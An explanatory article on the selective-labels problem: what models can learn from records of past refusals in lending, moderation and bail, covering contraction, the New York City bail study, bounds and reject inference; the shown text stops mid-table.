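# What AI systems learn from records of past refusals and objections

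## What a record of refusals shows and what it leaves out

Many AI systems learn from earlier decisions made by people or other machines. A bank trains credit-scoring software on its old loan files, a social network trains a filter on posts its moderators deleted, and a developer trains a chatbot on requests paired with sample refusals. Much of this material consists of refusals, meaning decisions not to allow, grant or do something. Refusals are awkward to learn from because they usually end the case. A bank that turns an applicant away rarely finds out whether she would have repaid, so her file lacks the most useful fact. How much this matters depends on what the record keepers wrote down and what they later want a system to learn from it.

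### Learning from examples

A machine-learning system learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Each example has features, which are the recorded facts about a case (such as an applicant's income or the words of a post), and a label, which is the answer attached to that case. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations for people who document medical data, gives several examples of labels: a radiologist's reading of an image, a blood measurement that indicates a heart attack, and the cost of a patient's care, used as a stand-in for how much care the patient needs.

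Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, in the hope that the match carries over to new cases. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories such as "accept" and "refuse". It often works in two steps, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out. The model estimates the probability of an outcome from the features, then compares that probability with a threshold. A lender with a threshold of 20 per cent refuses everyone whose predicted chance of default is higher.

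This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct. A model learns wrong labels as readily as right ones, and the usual test of its accuracy uses held-out examples with labels from the same source.

### Notation

X stands for the recorded features of a case and D for the decision, with D = 1 for acceptance and D = 0 for refusal. Y is the outcome the decision maker tries to predict. For a loan, Y = 1 if the borrower defaults and Y = 0 if she repays. U stands for unobservables, facts the decision maker saw and acted on that are missing from the data. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a physician who looks at test results a model never receives and a social worker who weighs what a caller said.

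Liu and colleagues use potential outcomes, in which Y(1) is what would happen after acceptance and Y(0) is what would happen after refusal. Only one of the two ever occurs. For a refused borrower, the quantity of interest is Y(1). *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes two ways such an outcome can be missing. It may exist but be unobserved, as when a patient has not been tested for a disease and a later test could show whether they have it. Or it may come into existence only through acceptance, as with a loan, which has no repayment history unless someone grants it.

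### One thousand applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and accepts 600. Of the 600 borrowers, 540 repay and 60 default. Of the 400 it refuses, 300 would have repaid and 100 would have defaulted. These numbers are invented. A real lender could not know how many of the 400 would have repaid, because it never lent to them.

What the lender could learn depends on the kind of record it kept. An outcome record lists every case and decision, but gives results only for the accepted cases. In a decision record, the label to learn is the past decision itself, such as "refused". An objection log has entries only for cases where someone objected or stepped in. In lending, a supervisor would watch automatic approvals and write down her vetoes.

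| Applicants | Number | Outcome record | Decision record | Objection log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repaid | 540 | Visible as a group | Mixed into 600 "accepted" | No entry |
| Accepted, defaulted | 60 | Visible as a group | Mixed into 600 "accepted" | No entry |
| Refused, would have repaid | 300 | Mixed into 400 "refused" | Mixed into 400 "refused" | Mixed into 400 vetoes |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 100 | Mixed into 400 "refused" | Mixed into 400 "refused" | Mixed into 400 vetoes |

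These records may include the names and incomes of the 300 applicants whom the lender wrongly refused, but nothing in them distinguishes those applicants from the 100 whom the lender was right to refuse.

### Outcome records: lending

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company whose loan officers decided on applications and whose data recorded repayment only for approved loans. When a proposed AI system would have refused a loan that the officers had approved, D'Amour could check whether the borrower defaulted, but the data had no repayment outcomes for loans that the system would have approved and the officers had refused.

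A new model might accept 50 of the 400 refused applicants in the table. Without further assumptions, the number of defaults among those 50 could be anywhere from 0 to 50. D'Amour, explaining results by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives a more general version of this. In a comparison of how well the officers and the model sort good risks from bad, the width of the range is proportional to the share of cases that the officers refused and the model would accept.

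Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. For example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released him. Researchers who study diagnostic tests use the term "verification bias" for a similar problem, in which only selected patients go on to the definitive test that would confirm or rule out the disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term to a 1983 paper.

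Of the 1,000 applicants, the lender gives loans to 600 and sees 60 default, a rate of 10 per cent. Applied to the 400 refused applicants, that rate predicts 40 defaults, but the table has 100. Without any assumption about the refused applicants, the default rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. The true rate is 16 per cent.

Real records can leave out more than this one. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and recorded 169 defaults. The same arithmetic puts the default rate across all applications anywhere from under 2 per cent to 61 per cent. The American online lender Lending Club funded 223,102 of 1,839,397 applications in its 2014 data, and 41,161 of those loans defaulted, which gives a range of 2 to 90 per cent.

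The far ends of such ranges are implausible, and a lender can try to narrow the ranges by comparing refused applicants with accepted ones who have similar X. But some refused applicants have no accepted counterpart. Bücker found that the lowest credit score among Lending Club's funded loans was 662, and that 66 per cent of the declined applications fell below it. Even where a counterpart exists, the two people may still differ on U. If an officer chose between two identical files because of something one applicant mentioned in an interview, the accepted applicant's repayment is weak evidence of what the refused one would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that judges likewise have information beyond the recorded features, and so derives bounds instead of the single estimate it would otherwise give.

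Careless coding can also hide missing outcomes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes medical studies that give patients who had no laboratory test the same label as patients who tested negative. Doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, and a model trained on such labels may recommend testing them less often than men. Similarly, if a lender coded its 400 missing outcomes as "no default", its model would learn to rate refused applicants as the safest.

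### Decision records: content moderation

A platform's decision record stores each post with the moderator's decision, "removed" or "kept", and engineers train a classifier to predict that decision. The record looks more complete than a lender's files because no column is blank. But the label is D, so a model trained on it learns what the moderators did, including their mistakes. For the 1,000 loan applicants, a model that reproduced every past decision would score 100 per cent against the decision record. Measured by outcomes, it would be right in 640 cases, made up of 540 good loans it approved and 100 bad ones it refused.

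Moderation decisions are easier to review than lending decisions if the platform keeps a copy of what it deletes. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish outcomes that depend on the decision, such as loan default, from labels that do not, such as a human rating of whether a comment is toxic. Deleting a comment does not change its wording, so a second reader can judge it again from the copy. That judgment is still only another opinion, because toxicity cannot be measured directly.

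The refusals used to train language models are also a decision record, which developers build deliberately. They collect or write requests, decide which ones the model should decline, and train it to refuse those. Each label records the developers' decision. Nobody answers the declined requests to see whether harm follows, so the record lacks that outcome for them. Developers also choose which requests to include, so the collection may not resemble what users ask.

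### Objection logs: robot supervision

For example, a supervisor with a stop button might watch a warehouse robot while a log records each intervention, meaning each time she stops or corrects the robot as it runs. If she stops 400 of 1,000 movements, the log has 400 lines. The 600 movements she allowed are recorded only if another system counts them, and even then it is unclear whether she approved them or was looking elsewhere. A stop also removes the evidence of whether it was needed, because no collision follows either way.

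The length of such a log depends partly on how easy it is to object. For example, under commitments that became binding in November 2026, Meta must let users reach its tool for reporting illegal posts within two clicks, down from 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Reports could then rise even if the number of illegal posts does not. Statisticians describe this effect using a propensity, the probability that a case that deserves a mark receives one, given its features. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* writes it as e(x) = P(s = 1 | x, y = +1), where y = +1 means that the case deserves the mark and s = 1 that it has one. In the survey's example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on money and on how bad the symptoms are.

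### Wrongful acceptance and wrongful refusal

A decision maker can accept a case that turns out badly or refuse one that would have turned out well. The lender in the table made 60 wrongful acceptances and 300 wrongful refusals. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because researchers use them in opposite ways. D'Amour counts a good borrower whom the lender refused as a false positive, since the lender wrongly predicted a default. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) call the same applicant a false negative in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, since their model wrongly predicted no repayment.

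When a lender wrongly accepts an applicant, the borrower usually misses payments and the loss appears in the lender's accounts. When it wrongly refuses one, nothing happens that the lender would notice. D'Amour points out that defaults hurt the lender, while mistaken refusals mainly hurt the applicant. The lender, which keeps the record, therefore has good reason to count defaults but no ready way to count the applicants it refused who would have repaid.

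The problem doesn't show up at all in some familiar statistics. One is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender accepts, which in the table is 540 of 840, or 64 per cent. If the lender counts only applicants whose repayment it has observed, the share becomes 540 of 540, and it would be 100 per cent for any lender, however strict. For fairness between two groups, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the gap in this share is always zero when only accepted people are counted.

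The same three researchers construct an extreme case in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), in which every applicant would repay a loan. One in ten has the value +1 on the only recorded feature, and the rest have −1. The lender starts with a model that gives the feature some positive weight, so it accepts only the +1 group, and all of them repay. Retraining on those loans raises the weight to the highest value the model allows. Training on all applicants would have reduced it to zero, and the lender would have accepted everyone. Instead, it wrongly refuses 90 per cent of applicants, while its records show that every loan was repaid. The example is contrived, since the model may not give the feature a negative weight, so it proves that this can happen but doesn't indicate how often it does.

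*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) lists spam detection, credit-card fraud and motion planning for self-driving cars among the other fields with one-sided feedback. It shows that a model may never correct its wrongful refusals, even as new data keep arriving. Wrongful refusals are usually harder to detect than wrongful acceptances, but there are exceptions. A harmful post that nobody reports is a wrongful acceptance that goes undetected, and people whom a platform has wrongly refused sometimes complain.

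### A post removed and later restored

Suppose a moderator removes a post, its author appeals, and a reviewer restores it. This seems to leave evidence of a wrongful refusal, but it is not obvious which kind of record that evidence belongs to.

The removal is recorded as a decision, D = 0, and the restoration as a second decision on the same post, D = 1. The reviewer's verdict is a second judgment, not the outcome Y, because the reviewer saw only the post's content, the rules and perhaps some context that the moderator lacked, and none of the post's consequences. The platform gives this later judgment more weight. If its database overwrites "removed" with "kept", the original mistake disappears from the record and a classifier trained afterwards learns from the reviewer's decision. If the database stores both decisions, engineers can count reversals. Once the post is back online, other users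 can report it, and those reports come closer to an outcome.

The appeal itself belongs in an objection log, because it exists only where someone objected. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. In its first two years, platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms themselves came to regard these decisions as mistaken, but the 30 per cent is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because users choose which decisions to contest. In the table's example, if 100 of the 400 refused applicants appealed and reviewers correctly reversed 30 refusals, another 270 wrongful refusals would go undetected.

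Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform. One such body received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned the platform's decision in about three-quarters of the cases whose content it could review, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). This higher rate comes from a different and much smaller selection of cases, and it doesn't separate wrongful refusals from wrongful acceptances. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* explains that users may dispute reported content that a platform left up as well as content it restricted, so some of the overturned decisions may have been wrongful acceptances.

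## Selective labels: outcomes known only for released defendants

A short equation shows what an outcome record lacks. Take all the cases with the same recorded features X, and let P(Y = 1 | X) be the share that would turn out badly if the decision maker accepted every one of them. That share is a weighted average over the accepted and the refused:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) × P(D = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0) × P(D = 0 | X)

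The record supplies three of the four terms on the right: the acceptance rate, the refusal rate and the rate of bad outcomes among accepted cases. The remaining term, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0), is the rate at which refused cases would have turned out badly. It can't be calculated from the record because refused cases have no outcomes. A lender with a million applications instead of a thousand would know three of the terms more precisely but would know no more about the remaining one.

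For the lender with 1,000 applicants, let q be the unknown default rate among the 400 it refused. The overall default rate is then 0.10 × 0.60 + q × 0.40. As q rises from 0 to 1, the overall rate rises from 6 to 46 per cent, the range given earlier. The width of this range equals the lender's refusal rate, 40 per cent. To narrow it, the lender would have to refuse fewer people or defend some assumption about q.

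### No unobservables, and overlap

Two assumptions together would let us estimate the missing term. The first is that no unobservables matter, so among cases with the same X, refused cases would have turned out badly at the same rate as accepted ones. Statisticians call this "missing at random" or "selection on observables". The second is overlap, which requires P(D = 1 | X) to be above zero for every X that occurs, so that every X has accepted cases from which to estimate the rate.

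Suppose the lender's files record one feature, whether the applicant has a steady job.

| Applicants | Accepted | Defaults among accepted | Refused | Estimated defaults among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 480 | 24 (5%) | 80 | 4 |
| No steady job | 120 | 36 (30%) | 320 | 96 |
| All | 600 | 60 (10%) | 400 | 100 |

If both assumptions hold, the lender can apply the 5 and 30 per cent rates to the refused applicants and correctly arrive at 100 defaults. It could also weight each borrower by 1 / P(D = 1 | X). A borrower without a steady job would count as 440 / 120, or about 3.7 applicants, because the lender accepted only 120 of the 440 such applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses such weighting to turn its bounds into exact estimates when the two assumptions hold.

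Suppose that the loan officers also interviewed applicants and turned away those who mentioned gambling debts, but nobody recorded the debts. Perhaps 200 of the 320 refused applicants without steady jobs would have defaulted. The table would look the same, and the estimate would still be 96. The same paper lists interviews, free text, documents and unlogged history as typical sources of such "soft information". An unrecorded influence on decisions does not bias the estimate if it is unrelated to the outcome. If officers refused more people late in the afternoon, for example, the borrowers they accepted would still be a fair guide to the ones they refused.

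The record alone doesn't show which of these situations the lender is in. For bail, *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) argues that every method of filling in detained defendants' outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

Overlap fails for any type of applicant a lender never accepts, such as those with credit scores below 662 at Lending Club. For them, the weight 1 / P(D = 1 | X) would require dividing by zero. A model trained on funded loans will still produce a prediction for such an applicant, but only by extrapolating a pattern that no one has checked at those scores.

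The two assumptions are in some tension. A computer that accepts everyone below a fixed risk threshold acts only on X, so it introduces no unobservables, but it never accepts anyone above the threshold. Human officers make exceptions, which creates overlap, but often because of information that isn't in the file. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* likewise warns that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even without unobservables. Both assumptions would hold by design if a computer accepted people at random, with a probability that depended only on recorded features and was never zero, but few institutions have decided cases that way.

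### Bail decisions

Researchers have studied the problem most closely in American bail hearings. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge may release him outright, detain him, or set bail that he must post to go free. Here D = 1 means release and Y = 1 means the defendant would fail to appear in court if released. Under New York law, judges are to consider only the risk of failure to appear, while in most states they must also consider the risk of new crimes.

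Money bail complicates the meaning of D. As Liu and colleagues explain, a defendant who cannot raise the amount may stay in jail, so which defendants' outcomes a court observes depends on their money as well as on judges' opinions of them.

Bail has two advantages for research. First, researchers lack outcomes only for defendants whom a judge detained and a model would release. If the model would detain someone the judge released, researchers know what would have changed, because they can see whether the defendant fled, and a defendant in jail cannot flee. Second, many judges hear similar cases but differ in how many defendants they release.

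### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* used both advantages in a method called contraction, which compares a model with a strict judge by starting with the defendants a lenient judge released.

Suppose two judges each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear. The stricter judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. Researchers train a model on other released defendants, use it to rank the lenient judge's 90 by predicted risk, and remove the 10 riskiest, as if the model had detained them. Court records show that 8 of those 10 failed to appear, which leaves 10 failures among the remaining 80 defendants. Removing 10 defendants at random would leave 16 failures on average. The stricter judge, with 14 failures at the same release rate, therefore did better than chance but worse than the model.

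This calculation requires no guesses about detained defendants, because all 80 people in the final group were released. But the comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar cases, including in ways the records don't show. Random assignment would ensure this on average. If clerks had sent the lenient judge mostly minor charges, the model's 10 failures might reflect an easier caseload.

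Courts seldom assign judges by lottery, so researchers look for quasi-random assignment, in which the judge who hears a case depends on something incidental, such as who is on duty that day. They check it with a balance test, which compares the recorded features of different judges' cases. For example, the test failed badly in Philadelphia's eviction court, where *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) found that, within groups of cases from the same courtroom and month, different judges' cases differed far more than chance could explain. The balance improved only in much narrower groups, matched by courtroom, day and legal representation, which covered less than a third of the cases. Even when a court passes the test, its judges' cases may differ in features nobody recorded.

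Even with random assignment, the 10 failures depend on both the judge's and the model's choices, since the lenient judge detained 10 people before the model removed 10 more. If this judge was unusually good at spotting risk from unrecorded signs, the judge deserves some of the credit. To credit the model alone, researchers have to assume that, at each level of predicted risk, the people released by lenient and strict judges are about equally risky on average.

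Contraction also cannot evaluate release rates higher than the most lenient judge's. A policy of releasing 95 of every 100 defendants would free at least 5 of the 10 whom that judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Even at lower release rates, contraction can test only additional detentions, so it cannot test a model's choice to release one of those 10 and detain somebody else instead.

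### The New York City study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied these ideas to arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. The data covered 758,027 defendants for whom a judge made a release decision. Judges released 73.6 per cent, and 15.2 per cent of those released failed to appear. The rate for all defendants could be between about 11 and 38 per cent, by the equation at the start of this section.

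The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check and split the rest at random, using 80 per cent for training and the other 110,938 cases for testing. Their model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it only on released defendants. The inputs were age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race or ethnicity.

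The model predicted that the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants would fail to appear 62.6 per cent of the time. Judges released 48.5 per cent of them, and 56.3 per cent of those released did fail to appear. These figures don't prove that the judges misjudged anyone, because a judge who considers jail a very serious harm might knowingly release people at high risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction to separate the two explanations. If judges rank defendants correctly and differ only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge should detain the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases. They grouped cases by courthouse, month and day of the week, and found no systematic link within these groups between a judge's leniency and the recorded characteristics of defendants. They used the 577 groups with at least five judges and sorted the judges in each group into fifths by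 leniency.

The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants. The next most lenient fifth detained 6.6 percentage points more, which reduced failures to appear by 9.9 per cent. All of these extra detentions could have come from the 12 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only a third did. Using the model to detain the riskiest defendants among those the most lenient judges released would have achieved the same reduction with only 2.8 points of extra detention, or a reduction of 20.1 per cent with the full 6.6 points.

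The lenient judges might have been especially skilled, so the researchers trained a model only on those judges' releases and used it to predict failures among the people stricter judges released. If the lenient judges had been screening out hidden risks, the stricter judges' releases should have turned out worse than predicted, but on average they turned out about as predicted. In a further test, the researchers used the fact that the same judge released more people in some groups of cases than in others, and again found no sign that judges were using unrecorded information well.

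### Releasing people whom judges detained

The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the model's ranking of all defendants determines who is released. If the city released the same share of defendants as the judges did, failures to appear would fall by 24.7 per cent. If it instead kept failures to appear at their current level, it could reduce the share of defendants detained from 26.4 to 15.4 per cent, a cut of 42 per cent.

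Contraction cannot support these figures, because the simulated policy frees people whom judges detained. Kleinberg and colleagues assigned each of these people the failure rate of released defendants with similar recorded features, which assumes that unrecorded features don't matter. They illustrate the danger with gang tattoos. Suppose judges can see a tattoo that strongly predicts trouble but isn't recorded in the data, and they never release a young defendant who has one. Then every young defendant with a known outcome lacks the tattoo, and a model that released all young defendants would do much worse than the simulation indicated.

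The researchers give two reasons to think that the error is limited. First, they break the new policy into steps, some that jail a high-risk person and others that release a low-risk one. Most of the improvement comes from the jailing steps, whose effects can be seen directly in the data. Second, they calculate a worst case. At each level of predicted risk, they keep the model's estimate for the share of defendants that the most lenient judges release, and assume that everyone else would fail to appear. The policy then keeps 58 per cent of its advantage on failures and 44 per cent of its advantage on detention, which means about 14 per cent fewer failures or about 19 per cent fewer people detained. These lower figures are better supported than the headline ones, though they still depend on the judges having comparable caseloads.

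The researchers also tested whether judges made good use of information missing from the file. They trained a second model to predict judges' decisions, using no outcomes at all. If judges made good use of what they saw in court, they should have done better than this imitation, which relied on the file alone, but they did worse. Detaining people in the order the imitation predicted would have matched the second fifth's 9.9 per cent reduction with 4.7 points of extra detention instead of 6.6. Imitations built from a single judge's cases also outperformed the actual judges, so the advantage did not come only from averaging the opinions of many judges. On this evidence, much of what moved judges away from their usual pattern was noise. That makes the assumption of no unobservables less worrying here, though a few real signals like the tattoo could still exist among the people whom every judge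 detains.

### Judges' other aims

A model that predicts only missed court dates could outperform a judge on that measure because the judge also has other aims, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that their choice to study bail reduces the problem, since the law allows judges to consider only a narrow set of risks. Sentencing would have been much harder to study, because judges also weigh matters such as retribution and remorse when they sentence.

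The researchers first found that releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk of failing to appear, at the same rate as the judges, would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1 per cent and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 per cent. If the judges had been concentrating on violence, they should have done better than the model on violent crime, but they did worse.

The unrestricted model would have raised the Black and Hispanic share of the jail population from 88.9 to 90.1 per cent. The researchers then ran a version that stopped detaining Black and Hispanic defendants once it had detained as many as the judges had, and it kept almost all of the improvement. Other versions reduced both the minority share and failures to appear.

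Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, which a judge might also care about. To address this, they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that randomly gave half of 16 judges guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines more often than the other judges' decisions did. The researchers reason that judges who were already balancing their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because a judge might follow official guidelines just to avoid blame.

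Misjudged bail amounts cannot explain why judges released high-risk defendants. A judge might have meant to keep a risky defendant in jail and set an amount that the defendant unexpectedly managed to pay. But judges also released people without requiring any payment, and the riskiest 1 per cent of them failed to appear 59.2 per cent of the time.

These gains assume that judges would always follow the model, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that only a pilot could show the real effect. They also repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties and found smaller gains, either an 18.8 per cent reduction in crime, which in this dataset includes rearrests, or 24.5 per cent fewer people in jail. Those data don't identify the judges, so the researchers could not use contraction and instead filled in missing outcomes from similar defendants.

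Ashesh Rambachan later re-examined New York City's bail decisions and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### Correcting the predictions themselves

Contraction evaluates a model but doesn't fix it, and the model in the New York City study still learned only from released defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the assignment of judges to correct for this in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. They estimated the average risk of misconduct (failure to appear or rearrest) among all white and all Black defendants in New York City, including those in jail. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the groups to disparate impact, meaning that judges released white and Black defendants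 with the same potential for misconduct at different rates.

One method, which econometricians call "identification at infinity", starts from an imaginary judge who releases everybody. This judge would have no missing outcomes, and with random assignment the misconduct rate in the judge's cases would be the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, but researchers can estimate the rate from real judges' cases. For example, suppose that judges who release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of defendants see misconduct among 20, 22 and 24 per cent of the people they release. A straight line through these invented points reaches 26 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent.

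The weak point is extending the line from 90 to 100 per cent release. The judge who releases 90 per cent of defendants has seen misconduct by 21.6 per cent of the whole caseload, but no one knows what the jailed 10 per cent would have done if released. Without the line, the misconduct rate if everyone were released could be anywhere from 21.6 to 31.6 per cent. The closer the most lenient judges come to releasing everyone, the less the estimate depends on the shape of the line.

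Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, extended this to risk scores. They worked with linear models, which multiply each of a defendant's features by a fixed weight and add up the results. A researcher can choose the best weights for such a model without knowing every person's outcome, as long as they know the average rate of misconduct and how misconduct correlates with race and with each of the other inputs. The economists estimated these quantities for the whole population by extrapolating across judges, and then calculated the weights.

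The economists also adjusted the inputs. Black defendants in their data were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so a model that counts convictions gives them higher scores. The economists subtracted the part of each input that was associated with race among people with equal potential for misconduct. To do this, they also had to estimate the potential for misconduct of jailed defendants, which they again did by comparing judges.

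A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8 per cent) higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The adjusted model removed that difference and reduced the mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, by 12.1 per cent. Arnold and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to the correction for missing outcomes and report similar results with other extrapolation methods. The 12.1 per cent is an estimate that depends on the extrapolation, because the error for the whole population includes people in jail.

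Many studies that compare judges assume monotonicity, which means that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a stricter judge would release. An advantage of Arnold and colleagues' method is that it doesn't need this assumption, which isn't quite true of real judges. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) examined an appeal court in São Paulo where at least three judges rule on each criminal case, so disagreements are visible. When a judge from the most lenient tenth was paired with one from the rest, the two disagreed in about 4 per cent of cases, and sometimes it was the stricter judge who favoured release. The same paper uses the New York City data to calculate bounds on the effect of a release quota, and narrows them by assuming a limit on how often such judges disagree.

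### What several judges can and cannot identify

In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) work out how much these comparisons can establish in general. They treat the assigned judge, Z, as an instrumental variable, something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. This requires judges to differ in whom they release. Among defendants with the same X, the assignment must also be unrelated to a defendant's unrecorded features and risk. Finally, the judge must affect the recorded outcome only by releasing or detaining the defendant.

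These conditions alone give a range for the failure rate among all defendants. In the earlier example, the lenient judge saw 18 failures and left 10 outcomes unknown, so the rate must be between 18 and 28 per cent. The stricter judge saw 14 failures and left 20 unknown, which gives 14 to 34 per cent. With random assignment, both ranges describe the same population, so the true rate must lie in both. Here the stricter judge's range does not narrow the lenient judge's range of 18 to 28 per cent. If 20 of the stricter judge's 80 releases had failed, that judge's range would have been 20 to 40 per cent, and the two together would have given 20 to 28 per cent.

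For each type of defendant, the lower bound is the highest of the judges' lower bounds, and the upper bound is the lowest of their upper bounds. Chen and colleagues prove that these bounds are the tightest possible under these conditions, because every value between them is consistent with the data.

Estimating a single failure rate, rather than bounds, requires a further assumption. With two judges, the formula that Chen and colleagues analyse divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases. Here that gives (18 − 14) / (90 − 80), or 40 per cent. This cannot be the failure rate for the whole population, because the upper bound is 28 per cent. Under monotonicity, it is the failure rate of the 10 extra people whom only the lenient judge would release. These borderline defendants are probably riskier than most.

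The formula gives the right answer for all defendants only if there are "no unmeasured common effect modifiers". Roughly, this means that the unrecorded facts that determine how much the choice of judge changes a defendant's chance of release must be uncorrelated with his risk. The condition holds if the recorded features contain everything useful for predicting the outcome, or if unrecorded facts change the chance of release by the same amount whichever judge decides. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings. It is hard to defend for bail, because judges presumably agree about the safest defendants and differ over the riskier ones.

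They also tested whether a model can learn from ranges instead of single numbers, by choosing the classifier with the smallest worst-case error. They took 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment, simulated 10 loan officers who refused some of them, and hid the outcomes of the refused loans. The advantage of their methods over ordinary training grew as the officers relied more on an unrecorded factor. The range-based version was more accurate even when the data satisfied the condition for exact answers, perhaps because the formula's ratio is difficult to estimate. But the officers were simulated, and the researchers assigned them at random, which real banks may not do.

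*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* examines, without relying on several judges, which combinations of accuracy and fairness any algorithm could achieve and whether an existing algorithm could be improved without becoming less accurate or less fair. When the missing outcomes could be anything, the best achievable combinations are known only within a range. That range is sometimes enough to choose between two algorithms, because the paper proves that one can sometimes beat the other whatever the missing outcomes are.

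The proof assumes that the existing algorithm was right about every case with a missing outcome. For example, suppose that an existing algorithm and a challenger disagree about 100 defendants, of whom 70 have known outcomes. The challenger is right about 55 of the 70 and the existing algorithm about 15. Even if the existing algorithm is right about all of the other 30, the challenger makes 10 fewer mistakes. Under the paper's definition, the challenger is an improvement only if it makes fewer mistakes for each of two groups, such as Black and white defendants, and doesn't widen the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions.

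This result still needs some overlap, because it excludes any type of defendant for whom the record has no outcomes, or outcomes of only one kind. It also works best when the two algorithms disagree mainly about people whom judges released. If they disagree mostly about people whom judges detained, giving the existing algorithm the benefit of the doubt will usually keep it from being found worse, even if it is.

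## Reject inference: estimating what refused borrowers would have done

A lender that puts every application through the same scoring model has no lenient and strict judges to compare. Credit analysts have their own, older methods, known as reject inference, for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. Most of these methods fill in the missing outcomes and then train a new model on accepted and refused applicants together.

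*Reject Inference*, an essay by adimajo drawn from a doctoral thesis, shows that when a lender skips this step and trains only on its borrowers, it in effect assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as borrowers with the same recorded features.

### Extrapolation, reweighting and parcelling

In extrapolation, the lender trains a model on its borrowers and uses it to predict each refused applicant's chance of default. It then turns those predictions into labels. With a hard cut-off, the lender labels applicants above a chosen probability as defaults and the rest as repayments. In "fuzzy augmentation", each refused applicant enters the data twice, once as a default and once as a repayment, with each copy weighted by the predicted probability of that outcome. The lender then trains a second model on the borrowers and refused applicants together.

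Reweighting, which credit analysts also call augmentation, gives more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants. In *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, Crook and Banasik describe the usual procedure. The lender fits a model that predicts acceptance and sorts all applicants into bands by that prediction. It then weights each borrower by one over the band's acceptance rate and trains its default model on the weighted borrowers. This is much like the earlier weighting by 1 / P(D = 1 | X). The method assumes that refused and accepted applicants in the same band carry the same risk.

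Parcelling drops that assumption. The analyst sorts refused applicants into bands by predicted risk, looks up the default rate among borrowers in each band, and raises it by some factor. She then randomly labels that share of the band's refused applicants as defaults. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that parcelling can correct for differences the data doesn't capture if the analyst picks the right factor. Lenders still use it. *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* (2025), a study of subprime lending, reports that a form of parcelling was crucial to its model.

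For example, take 40 of the 400 applicants the lender refused in the earlier tables, 8 with a steady job and 32 without. Among borrowers, 5 per cent of those with steady jobs defaulted, as did 30 per cent of the others. Suppose an analyst who uses parcelling doubles both rates.

| Method | Defaults among 8 with a steady job | Defaults among 32 without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 0.4 | 9.6 | 10 |
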